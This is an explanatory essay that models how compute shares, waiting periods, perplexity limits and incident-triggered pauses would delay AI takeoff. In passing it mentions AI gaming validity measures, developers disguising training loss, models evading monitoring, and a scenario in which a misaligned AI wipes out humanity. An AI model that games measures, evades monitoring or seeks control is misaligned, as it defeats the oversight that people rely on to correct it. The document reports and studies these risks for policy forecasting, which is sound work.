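[(1 − τ)·(1 + ρ)]^λ

The two effects cancel when ρ = τ/(1 − τ). If safety work uses 20% of compute, a 25% gain in useful research is needed to offset it, whatever the value of λ. With a 10% gain, the 12-month takeoff would last 12.8 months. With a 45% gain, the amount gained by eliminating false results in an earlier invented example, it would last 11.1 months.

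The break-even point changes if the model separates researchers from the experiments they run. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labour includes people and AI, and compute runs the experiments that test their ideas. If safety work takes 20% of the compute for experiments, labour has to become 20% more useful to make up for it. If AI does all the research and safety work also takes 20% of the chips that run the AI researchers, the remaining AI researchers have to become 50% more useful. The gain has to be this large because good researchers can only partly compensate for missing experiments.

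A different model, from *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), gives an idea of how much reliability could matter. It modifies the AI Futures Project's model by splitting research judgement into two skills. One is predicting whether a gain in a small experiment will carry over to a large one. The other is judging "validity", meaning whether the measured gain reflects anything of real value. Validity is hard to train because researchers struggle to measure it and to catch AI that games the measure.

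In ronbodkin's baseline, AI's judgement of validity improves one-sixth as fast as the other skill, and AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks arrives in February 2029. If both skills improve at the faster rate, it arrives in June 2027. That 20-month difference is more than ten times the delay from the 20% compute overhead. But it assumes the gap between the two rates closes completely, and nobody knows how much of that gap safety research on gamed results could close.

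### The AI Futures Project's simulations

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project simulated two rules that the US government could impose on AI companies.

Under the first, companies would have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research whose results they publish. That leaves 5% for capability research, including training. The simulation assumes that the safety research also advances capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, so capability research effectively gets 10%.

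The rule starts when companies reach "Automated Coder". *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines this as the point when the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The baselines for the compute simulation use either Kokotajlo's or Lifland's median assumptions.

The AI Futures Project's other rule would let companies use AI for AI research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier.

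In the simulations, both rules slow takeoff, but at different stages. The compute shares add most of their extra time at relatively low capability levels. The nine-month rule allows faster progress at those levels than the compute shares do, and slower progress at higher ones. That is an advantage if, as the forecasters think, haste is most dangerous late in takeoff. Extra time could also be more useful at that stage because more capable AI could, for example, help with alignment research.

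The growth equation gives a similar pattern. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an invented example of a company that uses 64% of its compute for capability research. Cutting that share to 10% divides growth by about 2.5. A tenfold software improvement then takes 38 months longer if software would otherwise improve threefold a year, but only nine months longer if it would otherwise improve a hundredfold a year. By this rough calculation, the nine-month rule slows progress more than the change in compute shares does only if software would otherwise improve more than about 500-fold a year.

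The assumed spillover from safety research strongly affects how fast software grows. If published safety work advanced capabilities as much as an extra 15% of compute would, instead of 5%, capability research would effectively get 20% of compute, and software would grow about 1.4 times as fast as the simulation assumes.

The publication requirement is meant to keep this spillover small. Regulators would find it hard to tell safety research from capability research, since much of it is both. But a company that has to publish its results pays for the compute while its competitors share the benefit, so it has less reason to label capability research as safety research.

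Publication could also make safety experiments less relevant to the systems that matter, because companies might leave out their best code and algorithms to avoid revealing them. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests starting with a safety share of about 5%, low enough to be acceptable even if companies used it all for capabilities, and raising it once the arrangement works.

Companies could also use the customer share to advance their research. They might have an outside firm generate training data with their models and then buy it back, or they might train on customers' conversations. The proposal would ban both, and auditors inside the companies would check for violations.

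Larsen and Dean's newer version drops the separate minimums and caps capability research at a chosen share of compute. The cap covers any work that advances capabilities, including safety research that does so as a by-product. Companies would log every job on their chips, sort the jobs into capability work and everything else, and publish the totals after an independent audit. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by roughly a year. The growth equation gives a similar delay, since cutting capability research's share of compute from 64% to 15% stretches a 12-month takeoff to about 25 months. Larsen and Dean think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to set up more lasting controls.

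The starting point of the August simulations is now out of date. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's November estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. The group calculates that AI's contribution alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. All the forecasters now expect an AI that could replace a company's entire human research staff to arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development much.

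This makes the August dates unreliable, but the contrast between the two rules should still hold. If takeoff is faster than the forecasters assumed, a fixed compute share adds fewer months of delay, while a minimum age for research models adds about as many as before.

### Waiting periods of 10 to 90 days

Amodei wants the law to require a 60-to-90-day wait, a much milder version of the nine-month rule. According to the details Lifland quotes, the wait would apply to a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities", and the company could not use that model to make future frontier models more capable until the wait ended. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei wants the line drawn somewhere between today's routine use of AI in research and AI that builds its own successors without human involvement or understanding.

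annawang would start with just 10 days and perhaps increase this to 90. The shorter wait comes with a broader restriction, because staff could use the new model only for safety testing, whereas Amodei's version would let them use it for anything except capability research. The period might have to grow because some problems take longer to find in more capable models, such as those that appear when many agents work together or when an agent has a long memory.

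The proposal applies the rule to a family of models as soon as any version is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait, so a company could not avoid the rule by releasing many slight improvements. In an emergency, an auditor could approve early use of one named version, for example to fight a model that was already causing damage.

Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* proposes a rule that sets no fixed number of days and would allow companies to use only publicly released models for their own research. Brinton compared Anthropic's internal and public models from late February to late September 2026 and found that the best internal model was, on average, about five points ahead on a capability index.

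Brinton's rule would put every delay to a public release on the critical path. It would keep the public better informed about the AI that companies use, but also give companies a reason to rush their release tests. Brinton does not expect the rule to pace AI development enough on its own.

| Proposal | Minimum wait before full research use | What staff can do with the new model meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
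| AI Futures Project | Nine months | Ideally testing, safety research and monitoring |
| Amodei | 60 to 90 days at first | Anything except making future frontier models more capable |
| annawang | 10 days at first, possibly rising to 90 | Safety testing, and further training of the model itself |
| Brinton | Until public release | Work other than the company's own research |

The minimum-age formula can roughly reproduce the delays that Gould and Bostock simulated for the shorter waits. If takeoff requires a hundredfold improvement in software, and software would otherwise improve tenfold a year, the formula gives almost the same delay for a 60-day wait as their simulation's 126 days. For a 14-day wait, it gives 32 days, compared with 37 in their simulation. It also implies a delay of about 16 months for the nine-month rule, but that wait is more than four times as long as any they tested.

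A government could combine a waiting period with a compute cap. The forum post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates caps as about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and the combination as best, politics aside. The cap would slow research immediately, and the waiting period would have more of its effect later. If one turned out to be much more feasible, the post recommends pursuing that one.

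### Doubts about slowing automated research

All these estimates depend on the assumption that AI already makes research much faster, or soon will. In August 2026, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, accepted that AI was taking over more research tasks but found limited evidence that capabilities were improving faster as a result. Anthropic's own tests showed its Mythos models on a steeper trend, but Epoch AI's independent measurements showed no recent acceleration.

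Even full automation might only keep capabilities growing at their present rate. Fist and Khan, who wrote a shorter version of the argument for the newsletter *Noahpinion*, suggest that a shortage of compute or diminishing returns to research could offset the benefit. AI could also keep improving at tasks with checkable answers, such as maths problems, without getting much better at messier work.

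If they are right, a minimum age for research models could slow AI progress below its present pace, because keeping up that pace would depend on help from new models. The AI Futures Project thinks the same uncertainty favours the rule, since people who doubt that AI will greatly accelerate research should expect the rule to have little effect and so have less reason to oppose it.

METR's November estimate weakens the argument that progress hasn't sped up, at least at Anthropic, but it leaves open how much of the acceleration comes from AI. METR guessed about 80%. Tadepalli puts it below half, arguing that when researchers become more productive, their company has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments, and that this compute accounts for part of the gain. If compute explains most of the acceleration, a cap on research compute would slow progress more than METR's figure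 implies, and a waiting period for new models would slow it less.

The Institute for Progress also warns against deciding lightly to slow AI, because more advanced AI could bring economic growth and new cures. It proposes that the government first identify which kinds of automated research carry severe risks. If companies crossed a set threshold, the government would encourage them to move chips and staff to safety research, protection against misuse, or useful applications of existing AI. Capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today.

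The think tank also worries that a government with no such plan would respond to a crisis with a cruder measure. It gives the example of a proposed ban on data centres, which would slow AI research but also leave fewer chips for other uses.

Reallocating compute could bring some benefits forward while delaying others. In Larsen and Dean's example, cutting the capability share from 64% to 19% raises the share serving customers from 19% to 51%. Customers would get more than two and a half times as much computing power but wait longer for better models. The growth equation includes only the delay, so it can't be used to judge whether the exchange is worthwhile. A hospital that needs more capacity to run an existing model would benefit, but a patient whose treatment depends on a discovery only a later model could make would be worse off.

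## Pauses triggered by incidents or capability thresholds

Some pauses happen only if an accident leads a developer or government to stop the work, or if a company's models reach a level of capability at which the company has promised to stop. A waiting period delays every new model by a known amount, but the timing and length of these pauses depend on what happens during takeoff, so a forecaster cannot treat them as a constant delay.

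### Incidents and thresholds

OpenAI's and Anthropic's training pauses in the summer of 2026 followed incidents. Good containment makes incidents rarer, but better monitoring may at first cause more pauses, because it reveals breaches a company would otherwise have missed.

A threshold is easier to plan for than an incident. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets "High" and "Critical" levels for three kinds of capability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI's ability to improve itself. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release. If a model reaches Critical, the policy is to halt further development until OpenAI has specified the safeguards and security controls such a model requires.

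The Critical level for self-improvement depends on the speed of takeoff. One sign is an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists. The other is a generation of progress, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. Each generation would then take about four weeks, so a company that waited three months to confirm the second sign would build about three more generations before it halted.

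The length of the halt depends on safety work. If OpenAI had already specified and built the safeguards, it might hardly need to stop.

### The proposal to limit perplexity

The framework binds only OpenAI. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued for a measure that all developers could use. Perplexity shows how well a pretrained model predicts text. Its logarithm, also called pretraining loss, is

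log-perplexity = −(1/N)·Σ ln(pᵢ)

where N is the number of tokens in the text and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower scores are better. A model that always gave the correct token a 50% chance would score about 0.69.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who expects "further transformative capabilities" at scores of about 0.68 to 0.7. Under the proposal, developers would agree on a limit based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross it only after reaching a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as finding a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring.

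Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, supported such limits in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They would let the limits loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. Forecasters therefore cannot yet work out when this trigger would cause a pause.

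Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the data but argued that loss is a poor basis for a limit because it leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning after pretraining. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures for four OpenAI models, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index.

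| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. The measure can also miss long periods of progress. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that OpenAI's pretraining scores changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although they have improved quickly since.

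Developers could also get around the limit. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, Kaplan thinks they could adjust training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. They might also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents.

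Perplexity is also hard to compare across companies. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers their perplexity per token. Researchers can correct for this, but a single limit on raw scores would affect companies unequally.

Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Training compute would not be an adequate substitute. Faisal reports that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so a trigger set at that level would have missed them.

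Even a perplexity limit that developers obeyed might only slow progress. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, studied 19 open-weight reasoning models. At a given perplexity, their capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best such models. Progress outside pretraining was therefore about 52% as fast as overall progress, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. Leading companies might behave differently, especially if a limit pushed them to concentrate on post-training. But the result suggests forecasters should assume that a perplexity limit would, at most, roughly halve the pace of progress.

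### A simple model of triggered pauses

Suppose takeoff would take T months of work, pauses begin at a rate of h per month of work, and each lasts m months on average. The expected length is then

T·(1 + h·m·(1 − c))

where c is the share of the lost time that developers avoid losing or make up later. If c is zero, one two-week pause every six months of work lengthens takeoff by about 8%, so a 12-month takeoff lasts nearly 13 months. If developers recover half the lost time, the increase is about 4%.

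If incidents occur independently at this rate, a 12-month takeoff would have two pauses on average, with about a 14% chance of none and a similar chance of four or more.

The pause rate h may also rise as AI becomes more capable. If h starts at one pause every six months and doubles every three months of work, a takeoff that requires 12 months of work has about 11 two-week pauses and lasts 17 months. More than half of the pauses fall in the last three months of work.

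Capability thresholds have a similar effect because the number crossed depends on how far capability rises, not on how long the rise takes. Pausing for two weeks at each of six thresholds adds 12 weeks, which lengthens a three-year takeoff by 8% and a six-month takeoff by 46%.

A single very long pause matters more than many short ones. If pauses occur at the constant rate but each has a 5% chance of becoming a five-year halt, perhaps because governments step in, the average pause lasts about three and a half months. The expected length of a 12-month takeoff then rises to almost 19 months. In about nine cases out of ten, there is no long halt and takeoff lasts about 13 months. In the rest, it lasts around six years or more. Forecasters should report these two outcomes separately, because takeoff would rarely last the average of 19 months.

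### Overhang

How much of the time lost to a pause developers later recover depends on what builds up during it. If they stop training and software research but chips keep arriving, they restart with more compute than before. This compute overhang can make progress after the pause faster than it would have been without a pause.

The growth equation gives a rough estimate of the effect's size. Suppose λ and β are both 0.5, so that better software and harder ideas cancel out and the growth rate depends only on compute. Suppose also that compute triples every year and that takeoff would take three years without a pause. If all software research stops for the first year but new chips keep arriving, the work then takes about 27 months instead of 36, so takeoff ends only about three months late. If chip purchases stop too, the work still takes 36 months and takeoff ends a full year late.

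*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* argues that a pause could be dangerous because it could make later progress faster. The model adds up three sources of capability: investment, hardware efficiency and software efficiency. Takeoff starts when the total reaches a fixed level. If a pause holds back software, the world reaches that level later, with more investment, better hardware and more software improvements still to find. AI researchers can then make those improvements very quickly, because better software doesn't require new factories.

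More investment also means more AI researchers, because the chips used for a training run can run many copies of the new model once training ends. In the post's model, a hundredfold larger investment lets a developer run ten times as many copies, and these do research about three times as fast.

The post describes simulations of faster investment and says a pause in software research would probably have similar effects. When investment grew three times as fast before takeoff, the maximum speed of takeoff roughly doubled, from 24 to 52 orders of magnitude of effective compute per year. When the simulation left out the extra AI researchers, the maximum speed rose only from 25.5 to 28. Most of the effect therefore depends on how much those researchers contribute, which the post says may be greatly overestimated, and some of the other parameters are described as arbitrary. Raising investment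 in Davidson's takeoff model also increased the speed, but the post says this is not enough to confirm its conclusion.

One commenter objected that the post treats the pool of unused investment as fixed, although it grows as the world spends more on AI chips. The post therefore underestimates the advantage of investing early, which uses up some of the pool before it grows. This also strengthens the concern about pauses, because the pool would grow while developers waited.

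The argument is weaker against a pause that gives people time to solve safety problems. The post measures only the maximum speed of takeoff, with the caveat that an earlier takeoff leaves people less time for safety research. A fast takeoff with good safeguards could be safer than a slower one without them. Developers could also release the overhang gradually, for example by raising Pachocki's limits one step at a time.

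Many current proposals would also create a different kind of overhang. A limit on pretraining leaves researchers free to look for better training methods, which they could use once the limit rose. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) lists this among Anthropic's concerns. Continued research also helps explain why Lifland expects so little time to be lost to Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay.

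Overhang is therefore most worrying when a pause stops software research, allows chips to accumulate and ends abruptly. Overhang shortens the delay from a pause, but a pause can still delay dangerous AI by a useful amount if governments also limit chip supply or restart development slowly.

### Pauses in scenario forecasts

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a forecast told as a story, and one of its two endings includes a pause triggered by an incident. The endings start from roughly the same premises and split after researchers at the leading company find evidence that its newest model is misaligned. In the "race" ending, the company carries on and AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the "slowdown" ending, the company restricts the model and builds safer successors, but a small group ends up with enormous power.

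The team aimed to predict accurately and did not recommend either ending. It wrote the race ending first, then added the slowdown to show a more hopeful outcome. When the scenario came out, the team considered 2027 the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, though its median dates were somewhat later. Forecasters still have to estimate how likely a slowdown is, because having two endings doesn't mean each has a 50% chance.

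*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, describes a much longer delay. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, which postpones superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Companies publish all their AI research, and dozens of them catch up with the frontier. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the aim is to spread development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

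In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, incidents help bring about a deal between the United States and China. Several "Mythos moments" convince the American government that AI is getting out of control. The government believes China would continue its research if the United States slowed down alone, so it seeks a joint agreement.

The AI Futures Project recommends the deal but presents what happens after it as a prediction. The scenario can therefore help a forecaster estimate what a successful deal would do, but not how likely a deal is. It contrasts Plan A with four other ways the United States might respond. The group did not expect the leading company to slow down by itself, and the pauses later that summer lasted only weeks.

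Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, rather than wait until 2029, to gain time and show China that the United States was serious. He would then try to negotiate a slowdown. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have development resume as slowly as possible without losing the lead. The pause might last months or many years, depending on the talks.

### Combining paused and unpaused paths

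The AI Futures Project's current forecasts and Davidson's personal forecast leave out major deliberate slowdowns, so readers who expect such a slowdown would need to adjust them.

One way is to estimate a separate distribution for each path and weight it by the path's probability:

P(by year t) = Σ wᵢ·Pᵢ(by year t)

The weights wᵢ add up to 1. The table uses invented figures for the chance that superintelligence arrives by the end of each year. The delayed rows shift the no-pause forecast one or ten years later.

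| Path | Weight | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 50% | 45% | 65% | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| Pauses adding one year | 35% | 20% | 45% | 65% | 88% | 94% |
| Agreement adding ten years | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 75% |
| Combined forecast | 100% | 30% | 48% | 60% | 76% | 92% |

The median moves from spring 2029 to early 2030, a shift of about 11 months. The average delay is longer, at 22 months, because it includes the small chance of a ten-year delay. Adding 22 months to every path would wrongly cut the chance of superintelligence by the end of 2028 to about 3%. Half the weight is on a path where nobody pauses, and the chance on that path is 45%.

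When politics changes, a forecaster can adjust the weights without revising the technical forecast. Kokotajlo has already revised his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt Plan A, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. If the weight on a ten-year delay rose from 15% to 30% and the weight on no pause fell to 35%, the chance of superintelligence by the end of 2030 would drop from 60% to 49%.

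Fixed weights are still a simplification, because the chance of a pause depends on how takeoff unfolds. A takeoff lasting a few months may cause more incidents per month but leave little time to negotiate an agreement. A simulation can account for this by checking at each step whether an incident has happened or a model has crossed a threshold. It would then draw a length for any pause, let chips accumulate and algorithms improve in the meantime, and record when takeoff ends. Over thousands of runs, long pauses would mostly appear in takeoffs slow enough for governments to respond.
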